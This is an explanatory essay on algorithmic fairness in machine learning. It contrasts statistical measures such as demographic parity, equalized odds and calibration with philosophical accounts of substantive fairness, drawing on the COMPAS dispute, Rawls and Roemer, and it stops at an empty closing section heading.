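# Substantive fairness in machine learning: what it requires, how it might be built in, and what stands in the way

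## Statistical fairness measures and what substantive fairness adds

Banks, courts, employers and universities use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, who gets an interview and who gets a place. A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers study when such decisions are fair, in a field called algorithmic fairness. Most of their tests compare statistics between groups at the moment of decision. For example, a test might check whether a model turns down Black and white applicants at the same rate, or whether it makes mistakes about them equally often.

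Tests of this kind mostly express *formal fairness*, which means judging everyone by the same relevant standard at the moment of decision, regardless of what came before or what follows. *Substantive fairness* also depends on people's real opportunities, outcomes or social standing, including how they came to differ. A bank that applies one income requirement to every applicant is formally fair, but whether it is substantively fair depends on why some applicants earn less and how a refusal affects them.

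The distinction predates machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, an overview of the field, points out that any decision based on past data can carry old injustice forward, whether or not a computer is involved. Machine learning increases the scale of the problem and picks up patterns that earlier methods missed. It also requires designers to state their standard of fairness precisely enough to check, and when they did, they found that several reasonable standards conflict.

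### From records to a decision

The *learning pipeline* is the series of steps that lead from a question to a decision about a person. For example, a court has to decide which defendants to release before trial.

Someone has to decide what the court wants to know, which might be who is likely to commit another crime or who needs drug treatment. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reports that most modern risk tools in American courts began as guides to treatment. Judges now also see the scores when they set bail and pass sentence.

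Developers next choose a *target*, or *label*, which is the recorded outcome that the model will predict. Courts have no list of everyone who has committed a crime, so developers usually use arrest records instead. The computer scientists Roth and Morgenstern ask whether arrests are an equally good proxy for crime in every population. If police stop Black people more often than white people who behave the same way, arrest records will exaggerate any difference in offending, and a model that predicts arrests perfectly will reproduce that exaggeration.

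Developers then gather the label for each past case, along with features that might help to predict it. COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica investigated, comes with a questionnaire of 137 items, which include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the person's friends take drugs, but not race. According to the *Official Response to Science Advances* by equivant, which makes COMPAS, most of the items record a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The company therefore disputes the common description of COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs.

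In training, a computer adjusts the weight on each feature until the formula's output comes as close as possible to the labels of the past cases. The output is a score that one can often read as a probability. If a score of 0.7 is accurate, about seven in ten of the people who receive it will have the outcome, though any particular person may not.

A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and anyone above the chosen threshold counts as high risk. People then choose how to act on the result. In 2013 a Wisconsin prosecutor and a defence lawyer agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Nothing in the formula required this prison term. The choice of action determines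 how much harm a mistake does. A wrongly high score gives someone a service they did not need if it leads to counselling, but takes away months of their liberty if it leads to jail.

### Three statistical measures

Y is 1 when a person actually has the outcome and 0 when they don't. Ŷ is 1 when the model flags the person, and G is the person's group. P(A | B) is the share of people meeting condition B who also meet condition A.

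**Demographic parity** holds when each group receives the decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The formula for demographic parity does not include the actual outcome Y. A lender that approves 60 percent of each group satisfies it, regardless of which applicants would have repaid.

**Equalized odds** brings the outcome in. It requires two equalities:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

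P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The top line compares *true positive rates*, the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly flags. The bottom line compares *false positive rates*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. For a defendant who will never reoffend, the false positive rate is the risk of being labeled high-risk, and equalized odds requires that this risk not depend on race.

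**Predictive parity** turns the conditions round. Among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome should occur equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

The quantity on each side is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are correct. It matters most to the judge, who sees the flag and has to decide how seriously to take it. *Calibration* applies the same idea to scores. At each score s, the outcome should occur equally often in each group, and a stricter definition also requires that frequency to equal s.

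Terms vary in this literature, sometimes confusingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as the share of *flagged* people whom the model flagged in error, which is one minus the positive predictive value. If equalized odds compared this figure, much of its conflict with predictive parity would disappear by definition.

### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility result

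ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 and 2014. It then looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants who did reoffend as lower risk, compared with 47.7 percent of white defendants who did. The differences in both error rates disadvantaged Black defendants, and COMPAS failed equalized odds.

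Northpointe (later renamed equivant) analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that COMPAS met predictive parity, meaning that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at much the same rate whatever their race. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) checked both claims against the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants, and both held up. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at thresholds of 4 and above, but it failed equalized odds at every threshold, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics thought more suitable.

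A small example shows how the two findings are connected. Suppose Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B have the outcome. These shares, 50 and 20 percent, are the groups' *base rates*. Suppose also that in each group, the model flags 80 percent of the people who have the outcome, and 80 percent of the people it flags have the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
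|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A blameless member of Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a blameless member of Group B, although the model performs identically for both groups on the other two measures. In each group there is one wrong flag for every four right ones, so the group with more true cases also has more wrong flags. Those wrong flags are spread over fewer blameless people, which makes each of them more likely to be flagged.

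Chouldechova gives the general relation. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group B. If the base rates differ and the model is imperfect, at least one of the remaining quantities must differ too. A designer could lower Group A's false positive rate to 5 percent and keep its flags 80 percent right, but only by catching 100 of the 500 true cases instead of 400. Or the designer could raise Group B's false positive rate to 20 percent by flagging another 120 people who do not have the outcome. That would satisfy equalized odds, but half of all flags in Group B would then be wrong.

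In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With everything else equal, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.9. Part of the remaining difference arises because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend and 52 percent of the white ones, and flagging more people also means flagging more who do not reoffend.

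The result also holds for scores, before anyone has set a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, combined calibration with two conditions that play the part of equalized odds: people with the outcome should have the same average score in each group, and so should people without it. Call these averages x and y. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so

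p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same as well. The only escape is a perfect predictor, with x = 1 and y = 0, where the fraction on the left no longer means anything. All three conditions can therefore hold together only where base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof says nothing about how the scores arise, so it binds a panel of experienced judges as tightly as it binds software.

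Chouldechova shows how unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties. If high-risk defendants receive a longer penalty than low-risk ones, then among people who would not have reoffended, the group with the higher false positive rate receives a longer penalty on average. The difference is the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and penalties twelve months apart, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would receive about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

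### Why like treatment matters

*Machine Bias* opens by comparing two arrests. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with only juvenile misdemeanours on her record, had taken a child's bicycle and a scooter with a friend. The two items were worth $80 together. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had faced no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for another theft. One can object to those ratings without a theory of social justice, because they violate the principle that like cases should be treated alike. It would be odd for substantive fairness to abandon that principle, whatever else it requires.

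The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *The Idea of Equality* that treating people differently requires a reason, and that the reason must be relevant to the good in question and must govern what actually happens. Illness is the proper ground for medical care, so when two people are equally ill and only the richer one gets a doctor, Williams calls the situation irrational. A public standard lets a person who loses out point to someone in the same position and ask what the difference was. It also limits discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Alex Albright's finding that judges free to depart from a risk tool's bail recommendations did so more often against Black defendants, imposing cash bail where the tool had not recommended it.

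People sometimes value uniform treatment even when cases differ. Airports screen every passenger's bags, though some passengers are more likely than others to carry a weapon, and many travellers consider extra checks for those deemed risky unfair.

The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle which statistical measure, if any, captures it. It also leaves the COMPAS dispute open, because "like" can mean people who will behave alike or people about whom the evidence is alike. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for the second reading. He describes a clearly fair prediction and checks which measures it violates.

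Suppose each person in a population is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. One method uses the label as the score and predicts heads whenever it exceeds 0.5. No method can do better, and this one ignores the rooms. Now suppose Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while Room B holds 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in the proportions given by their labels, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The method predicts heads for 12 people in Room A and 10 in Room B, which violates demographic parity. Its false positive rate is 30 percent in Room A and 40 percent in Room B, and it misses 10 percent of the heads in Room A and 40 percent in Room B,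 which violates equalized odds. Its heads predictions are correct 75 percent of the time in Room A and 60 percent in Room B, which violates predictive parity. Of these four measures, it satisfies only calibration.

The error rates differ because Room A has mostly clear cases and Room B has mostly close calls, which produce more mistakes. A difference in error rates may reflect only this difference in cases. The example counts against predictive parity, Northpointe's preferred measure, as well as ProPublica's. Hedden also gives a positive argument for calibration. If a score of 0.6 went with a 60 percent chance of reoffending for white defendants and a 40 percent chance for Black defendants, the same score would be different evidence depending on race, and a judge who took it at face value would be treating people differently because of their group. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a judge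 who knew about the discrepancy would have an incentive to take race into account.

Hedden claims only that the other measures are not *necessary* for fairness. Violating one may still be a warning sign of unfairness, and calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. He also concedes that rooms differ from races, since the people in Room B have not been oppressed and being in a room does not affect how a person's coin lands.

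In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) challenges the claim that calibrated scores carry the same evidence for everyone, because real people belong to many groups at once. Suppose 400 people have a score of 0.5, with 100 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and the outcome occurs in 30, 70, 70 and 30 of them respectively. Half of the Black people, white people, women and men have the outcome, so at this score the tool is calibrated by race and by sex. But only 30% of the Black women have it, so the score is badly misleading for them. Checking more groups does not solve the problem, because for any imperfect predictor one can define a group consisting only of the people it gets wrong. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, because a person's estimated probability depends on which of their groups is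 used, and the arithmetic does not determine which group is right.

Someone who defends calibration can answer that only socially important groups matter. This seems sensible, but it makes the choice of groups a judgement about society, and the example of the rooms was meant to keep such judgements out. Hedden's negative argument, that unequal error rates do not by themselves prove unfairness, withstands this objection better.

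Trying to treat people alike by leaving group membership out of the data can backfire. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of American "Ban the Box" laws, which stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Field studies found that employers relied on guesses about groups instead. Young Black men with no record did worse, while white applicants with a record got the benefit of the doubt.

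### The warrior society

All this concerns the moment of decision. Political philosophers call the corresponding ideal in jobs and education *formal equality of opportunity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* defines it as positions being open to all applicants and going to the best qualified by appropriate criteria. Many people find this insufficient, and Williams devised the standard example of why.

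A society attaches great prestige to its warriors, who need great physical strength. For generations they have come from a few wealthy families. Reformers open the ranks to everyone through a suitable competition, but the wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors, because the rest of the population is too poor to eat properly and so is weaker. When the reformers protest, the wealthy answer that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is unfortunate that the poor are also weak.

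Williams thinks most people would find this answer feeble, even cynical. Everyone knows that poverty causes the hunger and hunger causes the weakness, and supposes that something could be done about the poverty, so it is disingenuous to call the result bad luck. Equality of opportunity therefore requires more than relevant criteria. People from every section of society must also have an equal chance of *meeting* them. Williams's real-life example was the exam that English children sat at eleven for grammar school places, where success rose with social class. Suppose Smith grew up in favourable conditions and Jones in unfavourable but curable ones. Williams thinks that giving them the same test treats Jones's conditions as part of Jones, when they are part of what society has done to Jones.

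The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin (2014), in *What is equal opportunity*, considers the response that equal opportunity should never have meant more than a fair contest. He finds it "profoundly unsatisfying", especially when the stakes are as high as they are for the warriors. In his version of the example, a better test would not solve the problem, because he stipulates that the existing test predicts future performance well. The warriors' children are the most likely to become the best warriors, because of everything their childhood gave them.

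That stipulation separates two problems that debates about biased data often treat as one. The first is inaccurate labels, as with the bad test and the arrest records that worry Roth and Morgenstern, and better labels would help. The second would remain even with perfect data, which would show that the hungry applicants are weaker. A model trained on those data would satisfy calibration while selecting almost nobody from a poor family, and its designer would find no errors to correct.

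Arif Khan and colleagues apply Fishkin's wider scheme to machine learning. Fishkin distinguishes three domains in which opportunities can be unequal: the decision point, where someone hands out a job, a loan or a place; developmental opportunities, such as schooling, that enable people to compete; and all the opportunities a person has over a lifetime. Statistical fairness measures deal with the decision point. Khan and colleagues argue that this leaves formal fairness with two blind spots.

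They call one the *before* problem. People with advantages turn them into genuine qualifications before any contest begins, so a contest that rewards only qualifications also rewards those advantages. The other is the *after* problem. A candidate who gets a job also gets training and experience, and so enters the next contest in a stronger position than those who were rejected. The two problems reinforce each other, because winners gain the means to prepare for later contests. A model is part of this cycle because its features record the results of earlier contests and its decisions help determine who does well in later ones.

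The paper also offers a moral reading of the impossibility result, treating a group's base rate as a rough indicator of its life chances. On this reading, predictive parity represents rewarding the qualifications people already have, equalized odds represents estimating their future performance without errors that follow group lines, and the two conflict because life chances were already unequal. This explains why the conflict is greatest where society is most divided, and it directs attention to the causes of unequal base rates. But the reading fits the mathematics only loosely. Base rates can differ because the labels are biased, or for reasons that involve no injustice. And equal base rates make it possible to satisfy every measure, but don't guarantee it. In Hedden's rooms the base rates were equal, and the best available predictor still violated nearly all the measures.

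### Three meanings of "substantive"

Writers who call for substantive fairness do not all want the same thing, and the warrior society helps to tell their demands apart.

Some people use "substantive fairness" to mean **fair outcomes**. In *The Diversity of Objections to Inequality*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses "substantive equality" for the idea that people's lives should be equal in some real respect, such as income or overall welfare. He contrasts this with the merely formal idea that everyone's comparable claims deserve equal respect. In the warrior society, substantive equality would mean narrowing the gap between what warriors and others have, whoever the warriors are. Scanlon doubts that this sort of equality matters much for its own sake. His reasons for wanting to remove inequalities mostly depend on other values, which suggests asking what exactly is wrong with any given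 unequal outcome.

Others mean **fair life chances**, the idea that a person's prospects over a lifetime should not depend on morally arbitrary facts such as the family they were born into. Arif Khan and colleagues use this sense, drawing on John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity and on luck egalitarianism, which objects to inequalities that people did not choose. On this view, the remedy is to feed and train the poor children. Warriors may then live far better than everybody else, as long as anyone's child could have become one.

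A third demand is for the **absence of social hierarchy**. Ben Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, takes it from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose relational view of equality concerns how people stand towards one another. On this view, the core wrong is a caste-like order in which one group treats another as inferior, and unequal incomes or test results are its symptoms. A warrior society with well-fed children and open recruitment could still fail badly if the warriors it selected dominated everyone else. Green accepts that an organisation may need people in charge, provided they cannot wield arbitrary power and must answer to those below them.

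The three demands lead to different questions for a lender building a model. A lender concerned with outcomes will ask who ends up with credit and wealth. One concerned with fair life chances will ask whether an equally able applicant from a poorer district could have built up the same credit record. One concerned with hierarchy will ask whether its practices keep one group beneath another. Data on approvals and repayments help answer the first question, but the other two require information that the lender's files are unlikely to contain.

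### A risk tool that never errs

People who build predictive models naturally want to improve accuracy, and the impossibility theorem seems to give them another reason to, since a perfect predictor satisfies every fairness condition in the theorem. Green asks what perfect prediction would look like in a courtroom.

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, a tool that makes no mistakes would flag exactly the 500 people in Group A and the 200 in Group B who will go on to reoffend. The true positive rate would be 100 percent in both groups, the false positive rate would be zero in both, and every flag would be correct. Equalized odds and predictive parity would both hold, so the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe would not arise. If the court detained everyone the tool flagged, it would still jail half of Group A and a fifth of Group B.

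Green argues, citing criminological research, that past and present discrimination created the conditions that put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, and that the difference in risk is real even after allowing for biased policing. In his view, detaining people because of that risk, as if it were simply a fact about individuals, punishes communities for circumstances others forced on them. He also objects to the effects of detention. Defendants jailed before trial lose their liberty, become more likely to be convicted, and have worse job prospects afterwards. These are the same before and after problems that arise in hiring. Equalized odds addresses neither, because it constrains only errors, and the predictions here contain none. Legal scholars call measures that a perfect predictor always satisfies *bias-preserving*.

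Demographic parity does register the difference, at 50 percent against 20, but Hedden counts this against the measure. An omniscient predictor would violate demographic parity whenever base rates differ, and presumably would not be unfair for that reason alone, so he concludes that demographic parity is a poor test of fairness. He and Green agree on what the perfect tool would do but disagree about what the word "fair" applies to. For Hedden it applies, in the first place, to the prediction, and a fair prediction can feed an unjust practice in an unjust society. Green thinks it is a mistake to judge the prediction by itself, because certifying it as fair makes detention look like the proper response to risk and displaces gentler alternatives. That last step is a claim about politics, which the example of a perfect predictor cannot establish without evidence of what courts and legislatures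 do after adopting such tools. The example does establish the narrower point that a tool can satisfy both tests at the centre of the COMPAS dispute and still pass on an existing injustice.

In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. Hedden accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects. Where possible, though, he would rather address those effects through other policies. He compares the choice to a congestion charge that weighs heavily on poor drivers. A city could add exemptions to the charge, or it could keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. Likewise, a state could leave its risk scores alone and reform its criminal justice system or pay reparations. Hedden acknowledges that such measures may have no chance of passing, and that the people who design the predictions usually have no power to enact them.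 A company that sells a risk tool can advise a court on how to use the scores, but the court doesn't have to follow the advice.

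## Separating effort from circumstance

Most people would agree that hunger should not decide who joins the warriors in Williams's example, but other cases are harder. Suppose two well-fed applicants fail, one because he skipped training and the other because he has had weak lungs since birth. A theory of fair life chances has to specify which differences between people may affect their prospects. Anyone who wants to build the theory into a model must then find those differences in the data.

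### Rawls and the luck egalitarians

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", people do not know their class, intelligence or strength, so they cannot design principles to favour themselves. His subject is the *basic structure* of society, meaning how major institutions such as the constitution, markets and the family together shape what people can expect from life.

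One of Rawls's principles is *fair equality of opportunity*. People with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects of success whatever social position they started from. The applicant with weak lungs would still lose under this principle. Rawls does not think anyone deserves their talents or their parents, but he addresses unequal talents through a separate rule, the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged.

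*Luck egalitarians* want to go further. Richard Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes their aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. They often use Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *option luck*, which results from a person's voluntary choices, and *brute luck*, which the person neither chose nor could reasonably have foreseen. Losing money at a casino is bad option luck, and having weak lungs is bad brute luck. Dworkin argues that the state, like an insurance company, should compensate people for the bad brute luck they would have insured themselves against if everyone had been equally likely to suffer it.

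They disagree about what to equalise. Dworkin says resources, Arneson says opportunities for welfare, and G. A. Cohen says access to "advantage", a mixture of resources, welfare and personal capacities. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, recounts Cohen's example against Arneson. If Tiny Tim would be happy without his wheelchair, and the money it cost would cheer up Scrooge, Arneson's view seems to require Tim to give up the wheelchair so that Scrooge can have the money.

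A university following either theory would have to discount the effects of an applicant's family wealth. The theories differ on talent, which Rawls's principle allows to affect admission but luck egalitarians consider brute luck.

### Ranking people within their type

People's efforts also depend on their circumstances. A child whose school has no library will probably read less than an equally keen child whose school has one. The economist John Roemer proposed a way to allow for this without measuring effort directly. He groups people with the same circumstances into a *type* and compares each person only with others of that type. If most people of a type study little, he treats this as a fact about the type, for which no individual is responsible. Two people at the 80th percentile for study time within their own types therefore count as having tried equally hard, even if one studied for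 far longer.

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) give an example with four job applicants, in which sex is the circumstance and years of education represent effort.

| | Years of education | Rank within own sex |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd |

The rule they call Rawlsian compares years of education, so Alice must have the same job prospects as Bob. Roemer's rule compares ranks, so she must have the same prospects as Ben. It may even give Bob a worse job than Alice, although both spent equally long in education.

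The name "Rawlsian" is a poor fit here. Rawls's principle compares people by talent and determination, and if girls in this society find it hard to stay in school, Alice's five years probably took more of one or the other than Bob's. Heidari and colleagues say that the rule needs a measure of effort that circumstances do not affect, but circumstances do affect years of education in any society where the example would matter. Treating people with equal schooling the same, regardless of what it took to get it, is only formal fairness.

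### From the distinction to a formula

To apply these ideas to a model, Heidari and colleagues start by dividing each person's features into two sets. The first, z, holds circumstances, such as race, sex or perhaps postcode. The second, w, holds the features for which people are morally accountable, such as job experience. "Effort" is shorthand for everything in the second set, whether or not it involved hard work.

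They then define three quantities:

- d, the *effort-based utility*, is what the person should receive, judged only on what they are accountable for.
- a, the *actual utility*, is what the person gets as a result of the model's prediction.
- u = a − d is the person's *advantage*.

If an employee's education and experience merit a salary of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model leads the employer to pay 0.5, then u, the salary paid minus the salary merited, is −0.1. Models always make some errors, and u measures how much each person gains or loses from them. Fairness then requires that equally deserving people have the same chances of gaining or losing, whatever their circumstances.

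Capital letters stand for the same quantities across the whole population. The Rawlsian condition is that for any two sets of circumstances z and z′, and at every level of d and u,

P(U ≤ u | Z = z, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | Z = z′, D = d)

Here d may depend on w and on the true outcome, but not on z or on the model. Roemer's condition replaces d with π, the person's rank in the distribution of d within their own type:

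P(U ≤ u | Z = z, Π = π) = P(U ≤ u | Z = z′, Π = π)

### What each statistical measure assumes

Heidari and colleagues show that familiar fairness measures follow from these conditions once someone defines what people deserve and what they receive. In this table, Y = 1 means a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and Ŷ = 1 means a prediction of that outcome.

| Measure | What a person deserves (d) | What a person receives (a) | Condition |
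|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Y | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | the same for everyone | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | the same for everyone | (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | Ŷ | Y | Roemer's |

The condition becomes equalized odds when d = Y and a = Ŷ, so that u = Ŷ − Y. Among people with the same Y, u varies only with Ŷ. If u must have the same distribution in each group among these people, then so must Ŷ, which is the definition of equalized odds. If d is instead the same for everyone, holding it fixed makes no difference, and the condition becomes demographic parity.

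A lender that adopts equalized odds assumes that everyone who would repay is equally deserving of a loan, and that everyone who would default is equally undeserving. The second assumption is doubtful if some people default because an employer discriminated against them. A lender that adopts demographic parity assumes that all applicants are equally deserving. Equal accuracy is flawed in a different way because it treats an undeserved raise and an undeserved pay cut as the same error.

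Predictive parity assumes that people are accountable for their predicted risk and that what happens afterwards is luck. Heidari and colleagues defend this assumption in some settings. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, even when they don't crash. But the proof has a gap, because it treats the two possible predictions as two ranks that mean the same in every group. Suppose a lender predicts repayment for 50 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B. The person at the 60th percentile of Group A is predicted to repay, and the person at the 60th percentile of Group B to default. Roemer's rule compares these two people, whereas predictive parity compares people with the same prediction. The two conditions match only if both groups receive favorable predictions at the same rate.

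The impossibility result can also be interpreted morally within this framework. Equalized odds and predictive parity rest on different assumptions about what people are accountable for. Heidari and colleagues argue that at most one of them is usually acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no reason to want both measures at once.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds a condition about stakes. Let a loan be worth w₁ to someone who would repay it, and let a refusal be worth w₀. The average utility of such people in a group is

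w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × TPR

where TPR is the group's true positive rate. Equal true positive rates therefore give equal utility if w₁ and w₀ are the same in both groups. If refusal does more harm in one group, perhaps because its members have no savings, that group can be worse off even when the rates are equal.

### The experiment with crime predictions

Heidari and colleagues also propose a new measure. Outside yes-or-no predictions there are infinitely many ranks, and generally no single model is best at all of them. They therefore follow one of Roemer's suggestions and average over the ranks, choosing the model h that achieves

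max over h of min over z of ∫ v(z, π, h) dπ

where v(z, π, h) is the average utility of people of type z at rank π. But averaging over all the ranks in a group just gives the group's average. The formula selects the model whose worst-off group has the highest average utility, and no one has to specify d. This is convenient, but it means that the method no longer compares people who made equal efforts.

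They tried the method on data about 1,994 American communities, each described by 101 features. A linear model predicted violent crime per person, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1 and reversed so that higher values meant less crime. The protected group consisted of communities where most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The method maximised the lower of the two groups' average utilities while keeping the model's mean squared error under a cap. The comparison method raised predictions relative to the true values as far as the same cap allowed. Earlier work had found that this kept errors similar across groups.

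The experiment measured the gaps between groups in average over-prediction and average under-prediction, and the average utility of the worse-off group. As the cap loosened, the comparison method quickly closed both gaps, but the worse-off group did very badly. The new method widened both gaps and raised that group's utility. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the wrong fairness measure can be "devastating" for the disadvantaged.

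They also say that they made up the utility formulas for illustration, and these formulas largely determine the result. With ŷ for the prediction and y for the true value, they are:

- mostly white communities: u = 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ
- other communities: u = 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y

A correct prediction of 0.5 gives a mostly white community a utility of 0.875 and any other community 2.25. When predictions are correct, a mostly white community's utility is always at most 1, and any other community's is at least 1. The experiment defines the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower average utility, so unless the predictions are badly wrong, that group is the mostly white communities. Their utility also falls as predictions rise, so a method that pushes predictions up will naturally score badly. The experiment shows that equalising errors and helping the worst-off group can require different models,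 but not which measure would help a poor or minority neighbourhood.

### Four ways to admit students

Arif Khan and colleagues instead classify theories of equal opportunity by whether they require fair contests or fair life chances, and by whether they focus on what people have done or on how they will do. Their example is a college that admits students on a single test score.

A hypothetical example shows the differences. Suppose 1,000 applicants from Group A and 1,000 from Group B compete for 500 places. Scores are spread evenly from 400 to 600 in Group A and from 500 to 700 in Group B, and the whole difference comes from circumstances. Suppose also that Group A students go on to do as well as Group B students who scored 30 points higher.

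| Theory | Rule | Admitted from A | Admitted from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | One cutoff, at 600 | 0 | 500 |
| Formal-plus | Add 30 points to Group A's scores, then one cutoff, at 615 | 75 | 425 |
| Luck egalitarian | Top quarter of each group | 250 | 250 |
| Rawlsian | Top quarter of each group, with extra support for those from A | 250 | 250 |

*Formal-plus*, Fishkin's term, corrects a test that underestimates how well some groups will perform. It does nothing about real differences in preparation, so it would change nothing in his version of the warrior society. The luck egalitarian row uses Roemer's ranks. Any rule that selects on rank alone admits the same share of every type, so it satisfies demographic parity. The Rawlsian row adds help such as tutoring, because a student from Group A would otherwise have to work harder than an equally talented student from Group B to do well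 at college.

Arif Khan and colleagues place equalized odds under formal-plus and reject Heidari and colleagues' claim that it expresses Rawls's principle. Their main objection is that this claim reduces a principle about whole lives to a test of one decision. Rawls's text supports them, since his subject is the basic structure of society, and a bank's credit model is at most a small part of that. Their earlier paper, *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), sums up his view as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". By the time a model scores an adult, it is too late to provide the schooling that equal prospects would have required. They add that equalized odds and demographic parity can stand in for Rawls's principle only if talent and motivation are equally common in every group.

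The criticism of the name is correct, but it doesn't change the algebra. Whatever the condition is called, equalized odds still treats everyone with the same outcome as equally deserving. The Rawlsian row of the table has a similar weakness. It identifies equally talented students by their percentile within their group, which is also how the luck egalitarian row identifies equal effort, and a test score can't separate talent from effort.

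### Where to draw the line

Heidari and colleagues take the division between circumstance and accountability as given, and leave it to experts and the people affected to decide. Roemer thought each society should settle it democratically. Both approaches require someone to classify every feature, and many features could fit either category.

Some people have a gap in their work history because they were looking after a sick parent. Anderson criticises luck egalitarians for treating such care as a voluntary choice, like an expensive hobby. She argues that it is often a moral obligation and that treating it as a choice is unfair to women. A hiring model will penalise carers if it attributes the gap to a lack of effort rather than to circumstance, and its developers can't determine from the data which is right.

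The line between effort and circumstance can also move until almost nothing counts as effort. Arneson argues that foresight, perseverance and strength of will depend partly on genes and on having had decent parents. If even perseverance is a matter of luck, it is hard to see what people can be accountable for. Roemer's method offers a practical way out, because one only needs to list the circumstances and treat the rest as effort.

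But the rest includes a lot that isn't effort. In the example of the four applicants, Anna has three years of education and so ranks below Alice. She may have worked less hard, or she may have left school because of an illness that the data do not record. Ranking people within a type means crediting or blaming them for their talent and for every circumstance missing from the list. And if one type tries harder on average, for reasons its members can take credit for, ranking within types wrongly treats that extra effort as circumstance.

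Adding circumstances to the list accounts for some of the missing factors but makes the types smaller. Ten yes-or-no circumstances define 1,024 types, so 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per type, and one person more or less could move someone's percentile by ten points or more. With enough circumstances, each applicant is the only member of a type and ranks first in it. Hu raised the same reference class problem about calibration, but here the choice of groups determines what people deserve as well as what a score means.

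### Recent attempts to measure effort

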